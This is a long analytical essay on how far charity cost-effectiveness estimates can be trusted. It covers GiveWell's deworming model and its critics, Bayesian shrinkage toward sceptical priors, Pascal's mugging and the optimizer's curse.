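In 2022, the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effects on people's happiness, challenged GiveWell's assumption that the gain from deworming stays constant for 40 years. It tried to reproduce GiveWell's model and found that the measured effect shrank from one survey to the next. It calculated that the gains decay by about 12% a year. Over 40 years, that would reduce the total benefit by 60% and leave nearly all of GiveWell's recommended deworming charities below GiveWell's bar of being 10 times as cost-effective as giving cash.

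GiveWell staff knew about the decline and gave two reasons for ignoring it. They had a strong prior that better cognition and schooling raise earnings for life. They also thought the 87% discount already allowed for problems such as decay.

The Happier Lives Institute rejected both reasons. The decline may well not be statistically significant, but neither is the average effect that GiveWell does use. An analyst who finds a mistake in one input should correct that input instead of relying on an unrelated discount to keep the answer plausible. The institute argued that if prior beliefs determine nearly all of the result, GiveWell should tell readers so and defend those beliefs.

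GiveWell conceded part of the argument and added an adjustment for decay. Cohen gave equal weight to the possibility that all three survey rounds are noisy measurements of a constant effect and the possibility that the effect really changed. For the second possibility, he recalculated the replicability adjustment separately for each round.

| Years after treatment | Measured effect (log income) | Share kept | Estimated income gain |
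|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.234 | 7% | 1.6% |
| 15 | 0.185 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.066 | 19% | 1.3% |

The total benefit over a working life is 0.115 log units if the effect is constant and 0.093 if it declines. The average of the two is about 10% lower than GiveWell's previous figure, so GiveWell cut its estimate by 10%.

This is far from the institute's 60%, and the 50% weight explains only a small part of the gap, since even full weight on decay would give a cut of 19%. The rest comes from pulling each round's estimate towards a prior that is constant over time. The measured effect falls by nearly three-quarters between year 10 and year 20, but after the adjustment it falls by about a fifth. The prior therefore determines how the benefit changes over time as well as how large it is.

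Cohen has good reasons to distrust the decline. Many participants were still in school at the first follow-up. Average earnings in the control group then rose from $330 to $1,165, partly because the researchers had started counting farm profits. The same gain in dollars is a smaller percentage of a higher baseline.

His evidence for a constant effect is also thin. He looked for other childhood programmes with repeated surveys in adulthood and found ten studies. Three suggested that effects decline, two suggested that they rise, and five were mixed. He calls the search shallow and has low confidence in the result. The constant prior is reasonable when the evidence points in no clear direction, but a funder who began with no view about decay would make a larger cut.

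### Higher earnings at someone else's expense

SoGive accepted GiveWell's large discount for statistical uncertainty but raised a different objection. After about 200 hours of research, Lewit-Mendes and colleagues estimated that deworming is 6 to 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, depending on the charity, compared with GiveWell's estimate of 12 to 19 times.

Most of the difference comes from "economic losers". Deworming might make people slightly healthier and so help them win better-paid jobs that others would otherwise have held. The experiment would record a gain for the treated group, but the country would hardly be richer. Comparing treated and control schools can't reveal this problem, and may overstate the gain further if the people who lose out are in the control group.

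Treated people may have earned more partly by taking jobs from others, which could explain why small short-run effects came before large gains in income. GiveWell deducted 3% for this possibility. SoGive deducted much more, because it assumed that self-employed people don't take anyone's job but that all wage gains come at another worker's expense. Across the follow-ups, treated people earned $41 more a year from self-employment and $81 more from wages, so only about a third of the total would be a gain to society under this assumption. That lowers the measured effect from 10.9% to 3.7%. After combining this estimate with the short-run evidence and making some smaller adjustments, SoGive kept 7.2% of the original effect, compared with GiveWell's 13%.

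The assumption about wages is probably too harsh, since some people earn higher wages because they produce more. The assumption about self-employment may be too generous, because a new market stall can take customers from the one beside it. The paper acknowledges that others could reasonably disagree with its method. Still, 3% is a small deduction for an effect that nobody can explain, and more precise surveys of the same people would not settle how large it should be.

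### Off the list of top charities, but still recommended

In August 2022, GiveWell removed four deworming programmes from its list of top charities. It had directed about $40 million to deworming in the year to June 2022. *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* (Green, 2022) reports that GiveWell still considered the work highly cost-effective, because the drugs are cheap and there is a small chance of large income gains. GiveWell also denied that the old dispute over the Kenyan data had influenced the decision.

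GiveWell had changed its standard for top charities. It now wanted them to offer a high likelihood of substantial impact, as well as at least 10 times the value of cash transfers. Deworming's expected value was high enough, but its impact was too uncertain. The programmes could still receive money from the All Grants Fund, which GiveWell uses for riskier grants.

The 1.4% figure could mean that deworming raises nearly everyone's income slightly, or that there is a 13% chance the Kenyan result is entirely right and an 87% chance that deworming does nothing for income. A donor who cares only about expected value would treat the two cases alike, but many people who give to a "top charity" presumably want to be fairly sure that their money helps. Dan Stein, chief economist at IDinsight, told Green that GiveWell had claimed its charities had the highest impact in the world, but that this claim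 also depended on having a certain type of data.

The new rule made GiveWell's recommendations clearer but did not make the deworming estimate more accurate. A speculative cause could not meet the same standard, however high its estimated value.

### Looking back at the grants in India

GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), published in January 2026, tests a different part of the case for deworming. It examines about $10 million in grants since 2013 to Evidence Action, a charity that helps Indian states run a national deworming day. The charity's staff train teachers, watch for drug contracts that are about to expire, and survey schools to see which children the campaign missed, but they don't deliver most of the pills.

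GiveWell had not modelled the cost-effectiveness of this work when it made the grants. It relied on its estimates for programmes in Africa that deliver the drugs directly, and on the argument that even a small rise in coverage would be valuable in a country as large as India.

In government data from five states, coverage rose from about 55% before Evidence Action arrived to about 80% three years later. If Evidence Action caused all 25 percentage points of that rise, the grants would be worth about 25 times the benchmark. But Evidence Action chose states where coverage was low and worms were common, and coverage there might have risen anyway. GiveWell estimated how much it would have risen without the grants and reached a best guess of 8 times the benchmark, with a 25th percentile of 2 and a 75th percentile of 16.

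| Assumption about the rise in coverage | Multiple of the benchmark |
|---|---|
| All of it due to Evidence Action | About 25x |
| Optimistic (75th percentile) | 16x |
| Best guess | 8x |
| Pessimistic (25th percentile) | 2x |

If the multiple rises in proportion to coverage, the best guess is that Evidence Action accounts for about 8 of the 25 points. The data to check this are poor. Independent school surveys matched the government's figures poorly, although neither source was consistently higher. Surveys that Evidence Action supported found large falls in worm infections, but a government agency found much smaller ones, and GiveWell could not resolve the difference.

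Officials in one state praised the programme and described specific problems it had solved. One official, who ran about 20 health programmes, valued the help with logistics. But Evidence Action's staff were in the room, which GiveWell thinks may have made the officials more polite.

GiveWell concluded that the grants had roughly achieved what it expected and that it would make them again. This reading is generous, because the best guess is a little below the threshold of about 10 that GiveWell used in the review, and there was no original estimate to compare it with. GiveWell had not paid for coverage surveys before the work began, so the most useful evidence can no longer be collected. It now prioritises these surveys when making new grants.

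The range of 2 to 16 also leaves out the largest uncertainty, which is how much deworming raises lifetime income. GiveWell did not revisit its assumption about this, so the range mainly reflects doubts about coverage. If deworming raises income by half as much as GiveWell thinks, all four figures in the table fall by roughly half. A funder who carefully reviews whether a grant led more children to take the pills may still not know whether the pills made them better off.

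### New results from the Kenyan schools

Using 23 years of data, Walker, Huang and colleagues (2023) found in *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming* that 22% fewer of the treated participants' children died before the age of five, or 17 fewer deaths per 1,000 births. They attribute this to a mixture of causes, including better health and living standards among the parents, later births and greater use of health care.

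Walker, Asman and colleagues (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix*, report almost the same result for about 10,000 children. In the control group, 7.4% died before age five. The rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the treated group, with a standard error of 0.7, so the result is statistically stronger than the one for earnings. It changes little under other statistical methods and weights. The fall in deaths before age one is smaller and not statistically significant.

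Taken at face value, the finding would make deworming far better than bed nets. The sample contains about 1.8 children for each participant, so treating 1,000 pupils would avert about 31 deaths in the next generation. Even if the extra years of treatment cost $5 per pupil, each death averted would cost about $160, compared with about $4,300 for nets in Nigeria. A result that good warrants the same caution as the original income effect. Both come from the same 75 schools, so any chance difference between the groups in 1998 could affect both. An experiment in other schools would be a more independent test.

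The Kenya Life Panel Survey has also begun a fifth round. In September 2025 the researchers registered *Pre-analysis Plan* (2025), which covers the round's second visit, but as of October 2026 they do not appear to have published results on income or consumption. Cohen expects GiveWell to update its model when the new consumption data arrive. If GiveWell keeps its current prior, the new data would have to be much more precise than data from the earlier rounds to change the estimate much.

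## How far should a shaky estimate be pulled toward a sceptical prior?

GiveWell moved its deworming estimate only about 4% of the way from its prior to the result of the Kenyan experiment. Statisticians call moving an estimate toward a prior *shrinkage*, and they shrink less reliable estimates more. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky made the general case for shrinkage and argued that most people who discount rough estimates don't discount them nearly enough. Models of speculative causes have the roughest inputs, so his argument would cut their results the most.

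### The reasoning Karnofsky was answering

Karnofsky was criticising an approach he called "explicit expected value", in which a donor multiplies several uncertain figures to estimate how much good a charity does per dollar. The donor admits that the result is very rough, but treats it as the charity's expected value because they think it is as likely to be too low as too high.

One of his examples came from Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages donations to effective charities. In 2010 Crouch defended a charity called Deworm the World. About 74% of its budget went to deworming work that, according to a standard reference book, cost $3.40 per DALY averted. Crouch reasoned that even if the charity wasted the rest, the cost would be only $4.60 per DALY, still less than the most optimistic figure for a leading tuberculosis treatment. He concluded that donors could recommend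 the charity without looking into the rest of its spending. But the $3.40 figure contained the hundredfold error that GiveWell found in 2011, which was far larger than the 26% waste Crouch had allowed for.

Karnofsky also cited the Back of the Envelope Guide to Philanthropy, which rated political advocacy for foreign aid at 8 to 22 times the value of giving to VillageReach, a health charity. He had met many people who thought charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because saving humanity is worth so much that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

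His first objections were informal. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. An explicit expected-value calculation favours the research, without adjusting for how much more certain the person is about the child. He also argued that relying on such calculations gives charities a reason to choose a programme with a high theoretical value and then disclose nothing about how well they run it.

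Several readers, including Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, pointed out that this is an argument against calculating expected value badly, not against maximising it. Karnofsky agreed that the goal was sound. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for him and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought the practical problem was still very general. He thought people who write down probabilities and payoffs are tempted to take them literally, even when they know they shouldn't.

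### A weighted average

Karnofsky's simplest illustration is a choice between two restaurants. One has three online reviews averaging 5 stars, and the other has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The beer-ranking website BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. With the same adjustment, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

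Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used a measure of error instead. Suppose the true values of charities follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the errors in estimating them do too. Then the best guess after seeing an estimate is:

posterior mean = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and about two-thirds of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean. The weight w ranges from near 1 for a precise estimate to near 0 for a rough one.

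In Karnofsky's examples, the prior has a mean of 0, which represents an average charity rather than a useless one, and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates a charity's value at 10. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1, the weight on the estimate, w, is one half and the posterior mean is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, w is 1/101 and the posterior mean is about 0.1. GiveWell's 4% weight for deworming would imply an error with a standard deviation about five times that of its prior.

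### When a larger claim deserves less belief

Karnofsky then considered estimates so rough that the true value could easily be zero or double the estimate. He represented this by setting the standard deviation of the error equal to the estimate, X. The weight becomes 1/(1 + X²) and the posterior mean becomes X/(1 + X²). An estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01. Above 1, a larger estimate produces a smaller posterior mean.

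This happens because a larger estimate is less plausible under the prior, but the evidence for it is no stronger. With an error this wide, a charity whose true value is X is only 1.65 times as likely to produce an estimate of X as a charity whose true value is 0, whatever X is. Under the prior, a true value of 0 is 1.65 times as likely as a true value of 1, so the evidence and the prior balance and the adjusted estimate is 0.5. But a true value of 0 is about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely as a true value of 10, so evidence of 1.65 to 1 makes almost no difference.

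*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas, 2013) gives a simpler case before criticising the argument. A donor thinks that an invention is almost equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, with one chance in 10,000 that it is worth 100. An analysis then puts its value at 100. Such analyses are right half the time and otherwise give one of the three values at random. The analysis raises the expected value only from 0.51 to 0.54. If the donor had started with one chance in 100 that the invention was worth 100, the same analysis would have raised the expected value to about 4.4.

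Many people try to be cautious by applying a fixed discount, but a large enough claim can overcome any fixed discount. For example, someone who assumes that a calculation is 99.99% likely to be worthless would multiply its result by 0.0001. An estimate of a million would still be worth 100 after that discount, whereas in Karnofsky's model it is worth about a millionth.

Karnofsky's result depends on how the error grows with the estimate, as the table shows for the same normal prior.

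| Estimate | Posterior if the error is always 10 | Posterior if the error is the square root of the estimate | Posterior if the error equals the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.90 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

If the error does not grow with the estimate, a larger claim always deserves a higher final value, however heavy the discount. Karnofsky defended his assumption that it does grow in a follow-up, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. He thought the chance that the right answer is zero stays constant across back-of-the-envelope calculations, so a larger result must have a wider error. This is reasonable when an analyst multiplies several guesses, because a 50% error in one guess changes a large product by more than a small one. It is less reasonable as a way to express general suspicion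 of high numbers, because the prior already includes that suspicion and widening the error for the same reason would count it twice.

### Priors with longer tails

A normal distribution has thin tails, so extreme values are almost impossible. Charities probably vary in value more than that. *On Priors*, an essay that tries to estimate the distribution from data, considers the log-normal and Pareto distributions the most reasonable alternatives. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of a charity's value follows a bell curve, so charities differ by multiples. A Pareto distribution has still fatter tails, and each tenfold rise in value makes charities rarer by a constant factor. The essay leans toward the log-normal, partly because researchers have found that many data sets once thought to be Pareto are log-normal.

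Karnofsky said his argument carries over to a log-normal prior if the formula is applied to logarithms. It does, but the results change considerably. Suppose the median charity has a value of 1 and one standard deviation is a factor of ten. A few charities are then hundreds of times as good as the median, which raises the average to about 14. Suppose also that an estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

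| Estimate | Median, if the error is always a factor of 10 | Expected value, if the error is always a factor of 10 | Median, if the error grows with the estimate | Expected value, if the error grows with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 12 | 3.2 | 12 |
| 100 | 10 | 38 | 2.5 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 119 | 2.0 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3,800 | 1.5 | 19 |

In the last two columns, an estimate of 100 could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, and an estimate of 1,000 by a factor of 1,000.

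If the error is always a factor of ten, a larger claim always yields a larger adjusted estimate, though an estimate of a million still shrinks to 3,800. If the error grows with the claim, the median falls as the claim rises, as in Karnofsky's original result. But a donor who maximises expected value should look at the mean, which rises, levels off at about 22 and then drifts back toward 14. Under these assumptions, a larger claim gives a donor almost no extra reason to give, but it does not make the charity look worthless.

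Guy Srinivasan, a reader of Karnofsky's original post, noticed that the mathematics behind it had confused the median of a log-normal distribution with its mean, which is higher by a factor that grows with the spread. When Srinivasan redid the calculation, he still found it very hard to get a large final value from a sufficiently uncertain measurement.

A Pareto prior weakens the argument further. In an example from Kaas, every charity saves at least 10 lives per million dollars, one in a thousand saves at least 1,000, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Charities above the highest threshold are a thousand times as rare as those above the middle one, but the threshold is a hundred times as high, so they contribute a tenth as much to the average. Evidence about ten times as strong would make up the difference. Kaas adds that most of the million charities are obviously not contenders,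 so a donor has ruled them out before calculating anything.

When rarity grows more slowly than impact, the rarest charities contribute the most to the average, and the average is infinite. This happens, for example, if charities that do a hundred times as much good are only fifty times rarer. Karnofsky thought the crucial question about any prior was whether rarity grows faster than impact. He expected his conclusions to hold wherever it does, and thought any other prior would have absurd consequences. Kaas objected that a probability has to come from a model of the world, and that leading to sensible decisions is not a valid reason to choose one.

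Fat tails also change how much ordinary measurement error matters. According to a comment on *How much do you believe your results*, a later essay about a similar example, estimates should shrink heavily only if the true differences between programmes are about as small as the errors in measuring them. If the best programme is ten standard deviations above the mean, ordinary errors can't hide it. This helps a donor who has trials of many health programmes, but it helps much less with a speculative cause, where the error may also span several orders of magnitude.

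### Where would the prior come from?

BeerAdvocate can calculate the average score of all its beers, but nobody knows the average cost-effectiveness of all charities, or which charities to include. Karnofsky asked whether the prior for a deworming charity should be the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average use of money for altruistic purposes, and observed that none of these figures exists. It is also unclear how strong the prior should be. BeerAdvocate never explained why it added ten imaginary reviews, and Karnofsky recalled that when it reduced the number, little-known beers ranked above the mainstream ones.

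David Barry, another reader, showed how much the assumed spread between charities matters. He assumed that a charity estimated to save a life for $100 was in the top 5%. If cost-effectiveness varies by a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95% of charities, the typical charity saves a life for about $4,500. If it varies by a factor of 10, the typical charity saves one for about $260. Barry thought this could explain much of the disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, though he later realised that he should also have shrunk the $100 estimate towards the prior.

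Karnofsky declined to give a number for his own prior. He thought his intuition drew on far more experience than he could write down, and that a formula containing only the parts he could justify would be less accurate. He admitted that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants. He used rules of thumb instead of a formula, such as demanding more evidence the more money or effort a proposal requires, and asking whether real differences or errors explain most of the gap between two estimates.

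Some readers distrusted this. One, Jonah S., argued that the true values of charities may differ by many factors of ten, and that intuition is often insensitive to differences of that size. Another cited research by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that simple formulas often predict better than experts do. Karnofsky accepted some of that research but questioned its relevance, because an expected-value calculation can be complicated and its inputs can be guesses. His answer is fair, but it doesn't show that intuition is any better. Experts learn to make good intuitive judgments by finding out how their earlier ones turned out, and donors to speculative causes rarely get that feedback.

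### Room for a vast future

Carl Shulman raised the most serious objection to the normal prior, which he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument", in a comment under a copy of *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long and prosperous future, then some ways of preventing catastrophes, such as tracking asteroids, must do an immense amount of good per dollar. Under a normal prior, that is practically impossible. Anyone who holds that prior must therefore conclude that humanity is doomed to catastrophe, stagnation or a cramped future, even though an opinion about typical charities can't be good evidence about the fate of civilisation.

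Kaas reports a related argument by Shulman about the present. Vaccinations in poor countries appear to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charities in rich ones. Under a normal prior, a charity more than four standard deviations above the median should occur once in tens of thousands of cases, and one more than seven standard deviations above it once in hundreds of billions. Differences that donors have already found would therefore seem almost impossible under this prior. Shulman thought a log-normal prior was better in this respect, although his doomsday argument still applied to it.

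Kaas added a thought experiment about a magic coin. The coin always lands heads if a vast future exists and people can protect it, and is otherwise fair. Most people would change their minds after a few dozen heads in a row. With a normal prior, however, it takes 72 heads for a true value of 10 to become as credible as a true value of 0, and more than 7,000 for a true value of 100.

Karnofsky replied that every model simplifies, and that nobody had proposed a better one that led to different conclusions. He also argued that many actions in history would have looked enormously valuable in a rough calculation, but few of them succeeded. Kaas questioned how much those failures prove. If each of five projects really had a 10% chance of enormous success, there would still be a 59% chance that all five failed.

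The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity working on AI risk, funded and supervised Kaas's essay. MIRI had an obvious interest in the conclusion, but readers can check the arguments without trusting Kaas. Shulman's arguments are strong enough to rule out the normal prior as a literal description of charities, and with it the result that a claim of 100 is worth only 0.01. They are weaker against a log-normal prior combined with a growing error, where the expected value merely stops rising.

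The two sides also agreed on more than the essay's title suggests. Nick Beckstead pointed out in a comment on the essay that Karnofsky had dismissed the argument that any chance of success is enough, but never extinction charities in general. Kaas did not think donors should fund the first charity to name a large number, since its work might be harmful or another charity might be better.

Beckstead also suggested defining the prior over all of an action's effects, including indirect effects on the far future. Saving a child's life might slightly speed up growth or make society more stable, so the gap between bed nets and preventing extinction may be smaller than their direct effects suggest. Kaas had already argued in his essay that it would be a major coincidence if saving lives in poor countries were also the best way to make humanity safer, but he said Beckstead's point was new to him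 and potentially compelling.

### Discounting the same doubt twice

The formula assumes the estimate contains only new evidence. Analysts usually mix in their own beliefs before publishing a number, and Kaas warned that readers who then apply a prior may count the same doubt twice.

Oscar Cunningham, whom Kaas quotes, concluded that readers should adjust other people's estimates only to the extent that their own priors differ from the estimator's. Suppose the raw evidence for a charity points to a value of 10, and the analyst's prior has a mean of 0 and is as uncertain as the evidence. The analyst publishes the midpoint, 5. A reader with the same prior should accept 5. If the reader mistakes it for raw evidence and adjusts it again, the result is 2.5.

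GiveWell's published figure for deworming, a 1.4% rise in income, has already been adjusted this way, so a sceptic needs a new reason to cut it again. It is less clear whether the same is true of a model of AI safety work that combines someone's probability of a catastrophe with a guess about how much a grant would reduce it. Both numbers are beliefs, and the person who chose them may have already lowered them because the first answer looked too good to be true, or may not have thought about typical charities at all. Readers can't choose the right discount unless they can find out which happened.

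Kaas expected disagreements about the prior itself to matter much more than double-counting. He allowed that an intuitive adjustment might still be better than taking the estimate literally.

### Checking a claim from several angles

In GiveWell's follow-up, Karnofsky considered what would make a high estimate believable. Suppose several people independently estimate a charity's value at X, each with an error as large as X. Averaging K such estimates divides the error variance by K, and the posterior mean becomes KX/(K + X²). When X is 10, the posterior mean is about 0.1 with one estimate, 0.9 with ten and 5 with a hundred. The posterior mean still peaks as X grows, but the peak is higher and occurs at a larger value, X = √K.

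Karnofsky concluded that when information is poor, donors should improve it before they compare numbers. He compared this to investigative journalism, in which a reporter looks for ways a story could be false. He doubted that more formal models would help much, since they tend to share data and assumptions and so repeat the same mistakes.

The faulty deworming figure supports Karnofsky's argument. Nearly all of the calculated benefit came from one symptom of one disease. That symptom was only about a twentieth as severe and a hundredth as common as the calculation implied. He thought an expert on worms would have noticed this by reading the details, but the figure went uncorrected for five years. While correcting the errors, GiveWell's staff arrived at costs ranging from $24 to $529 per DALY, compared with the original $3.41.

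Kaas accepted that more evidence helps but thought Karnofsky put too much weight on variety. Two independent observations that each double the odds of a claim support it as strongly as one observation that quadruples them. Kaas also noted that many observations of one step in a plan can't remove doubt about the other steps. This is a serious limitation for speculative causes, because nobody can observe whether good research lowers the risk of extinction.

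Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) treats Karnofsky's adjustment as a proposed solution to the errors that arise when a donor picks the highest of many estimates, although Karnofsky did not directly mention that problem.

### Pascal's mugging

The extreme case is a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky invented and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned into a dialogue in 2009. A stranger who claims to have magical powers asks for a small sum, and either promises an astronomical benefit in return or threatens an astronomical harm if the victim refuses. The victim thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. But if the probability the victim assigns to the claim stays fixed while the stranger keeps raising the stakes, the expected value of paying eventually exceeds the cost.

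In Karnofsky's model, the posterior mean is X/(1 + X²), which is close to 1/X for large claims, so the mugger's threat to an unimaginable number of people carries less weight than a threat to one. *Pascal's mugging*, an encyclopedia article on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a milder penalty, in which the chance that anyone can affect 10ⁿ people is about 1 in 10ⁿ, so the expected value of the offer stays the same however many people the mugger names. The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason for such a penalty. If a few people controlled the lives of vast numbers of others, most people would not be among the few, so anyone should be surprised to be one of them.

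A second approach drops the assumption that value adds up without limit. If the value of extra lives levels off, a mugger can't promise enough to outweigh a very small probability. But a donor who takes this approach must accept that, beyond some scale, saving many more lives hardly matters.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) tests whether a person could avoid the problem just by allowing for mistakes. It continues Bostrom's dialogue after Pascal has given away his wallet for a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days, which he thought had one chance in 10¹⁶ of being kept. At one unit of value per day, the offer was worth 100 units to him and the wallet was worth 1. His friend Arnauld points out that such small probabilities are very hard to judge, and suggests that Pascal plan now for the errors he is likely to make when he meets the next mugger.

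In the first model, half of muggers have a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, so the average probability is about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶ whatever he thinks when he meets one. Each mugger asks Pascal for his estimate and offers enough days to make the deal look 50% better than its price of 1 unit. If Pascal gives the higher estimate, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which are worth only 0.75 units at the average probability. If he gives the lower one, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which are worth more than 7,500 units. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem relatively honest and accept offers from those who seem especially dishonest.

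The second model adds a reason to expect overestimates. Suppose Pascal's estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high, correct or ten times too low. If the true probability is 1 in 10¹⁵, the average of 10⁻¹⁴, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁶ is 3.7 times too high, because an error upward adds more than an error downward removes. So he should scale down surprisingly high estimates, but also scale up surprisingly low ones. Russell concludes that allowing for mistakes only changes how large a promise must be, because the discount is always finite and a large enough promise will still overcome it.

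Pascal corrects his probabilities but not the payoff, so the mugger can always increase it. Karnofsky applies a prior to the value of the whole action. His version works only if, under that prior, probability falls faster than value rises for enormous values. Shulman and Kaas dispute this assumption about the world. Without it, admitting that one's estimates are rough does not protect against the mugger.

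A separate question is whether Pascal's mugging has much to do with actual work on extinction risk. The journalist Dylan Matthews objected that the argument from astronomical stakes requires knowing whether a charity lowers the risks by one part in 10¹⁷ or by vastly less, and that nobody understands the risks well enough to tell. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) agrees that the argument is weak, but replies that people concerned about AI risk neither depend on it nor use it very often.

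Kaas refines the reply by separating two kinds of small probability. One dollar given to medical research or a political campaign is very unlikely to change the outcome, but nobody considers such a donation Pascal's mugging, because the whole effort has a fair chance of mattering. A project is closer to Pascal's mugging if even the whole effort would almost certainly make no difference, for example because the danger it addresses almost certainly doesn't exist. A funder can apply this test to AI safety by estimating how likely the field as a whole is to affect the outcome, before dividing that effect by the money spent.

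## Why does the cause with the highest estimate tend to disappoint?

Shrinkage corrects one estimate at a time. Donors usually compare many programmes and fund the one with the highest estimate, which adds another bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this bias in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The *optimizer's curse* is the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated, even when each estimate is unbiased.

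In the simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and the estimates of their value have normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A donor who always funds the first option on the list will get the estimated value, on average. A donor who funds the option with the highest estimate will expect 0.85 on average but get 0, because the highest estimate is usually the one with the most favorable error. With 30 options, the expected value exceeds the actual value by about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage in Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

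The gap narrows when some options really are better than others, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes an error in their simulation and gives new figures for three options whose true values are equal steps apart.

| Step between true values, in standard deviations of the error | Average disappointment, as first published | Average disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
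|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the steps are two standard deviations wide, the donor nearly always chooses the best option but still expects too much from it. The overestimate is fairly harmless, since the money goes to the right place anyway.

### When noise picks the winner

The curse is worse when some estimates are much noisier than others, as they are when a donor compares health programmes with speculative causes.

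Suppose a donor knows that a health programme is worth 10 and is also considering twenty speculative causes, each truly worth 1. The estimates for the speculative causes are equally likely to be too high or too low, and one standard deviation of error is a factor of ten. The highest of twenty such errors is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above zero. Ten to the power of 1.87 is about 74, so the highest estimate will typically be about 74, and a donor who trusts it will give up a programme worth 10 for a cause worth 1.

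| Number of speculative causes | Typical estimate for the best one | Chance that it looks better than the health programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 15 | 58% |
| 10 | 35 | 82% |
| 20 | 74 | 97% |

The mistake becomes more likely as the donor investigates more causes, and much less likely when the errors are smaller. If one standard deviation is a factor of three, the highest of the twenty estimates is typically about 8, and the health programme ranks first about 70% of the time.

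No real donor knows that all the speculative causes are worth 1, and some may be worth far more than 10. But a speculative cause would probably top the donor's list even if none of them were any good, so being at the top is only weak evidence that a cause is good.

A reader's comment under Muehlhauser's article illustrates the same point with boxes of coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled accurately. Nine others hold 45 each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest label reads 60. Anyone who picks the box marked 60 gets five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box holds.

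In a simulation published in 2026, the true values vary as well. It compares 30 programmes by the lives they save per million dollars. True values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 for all the programmes, but the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50 for half of them and 200 for the rest. The noisier programmes are no better on average, yet one of them had the highest estimate in 93% of 10,000 runs. The noisier programme with the highest estimate appears to save about 390 lives but actually saves about 78. In the less noisy half, the programme with the highest estimate appears to save about 194 and actually saves about 155. A donor who chose only from the less noisy half would therefore save about twice as many lives as one who chose only from the noisier half.

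Here the donor at least knows which estimates are noisy. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) considers cases where reliability varies and an extreme result is itself a sign of low reliability. The top performer may then be a worse choice than someone with a less impressive record.

The simulated programmes can illustrate this. Suppose the larger errors have a standard deviation of 400 and the donor can't tell which programmes have them. An estimate of 200 could easily come from either group, and programmes with that estimate save 79 lives on average. An estimate of 400 almost certainly comes from the noisier group, and the average falls to 26. Karnofsky reached a similar reversal by assuming that larger estimates have larger errors. This example doesn't require that assumption about any single programme, because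 a very high estimate probably comes from the noisier group.

### Correcting before choosing

Smith and Winkler proposed combining each estimate with a prior before ranking the options, using the kind of shrinkage formula that Karnofsky later applied to charities. Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, called this solution "rather straightforward". He concluded that Karnofsky would be justified in some scepticism if he read a complex analysis that gave astronomical expected value to reducing the risk from AI.

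Adjusting an estimate with a prior works because it gives the donor the average true worth of programmes with that estimate. An unbiased method ensures only that programmes truly worth 10 get an average estimate of 10, but the donor needs to know how much programmes with an estimate of 10 are truly worth on average. If the prior and the assumed error are right, the adjusted figure is correct on average for whichever programme the donor picks, so the donor doesn't need to deduct anything more for the number of options.

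In the simulation with errors of 50 and 200, the formula keeps 80% of each less noisy estimate and 20% of each noisier one, so a noisier programme needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally. With this correction, the donor chose a less noisy programme about 90% of the time and saved more lives on average than by following the raw estimates or choosing from only one group.

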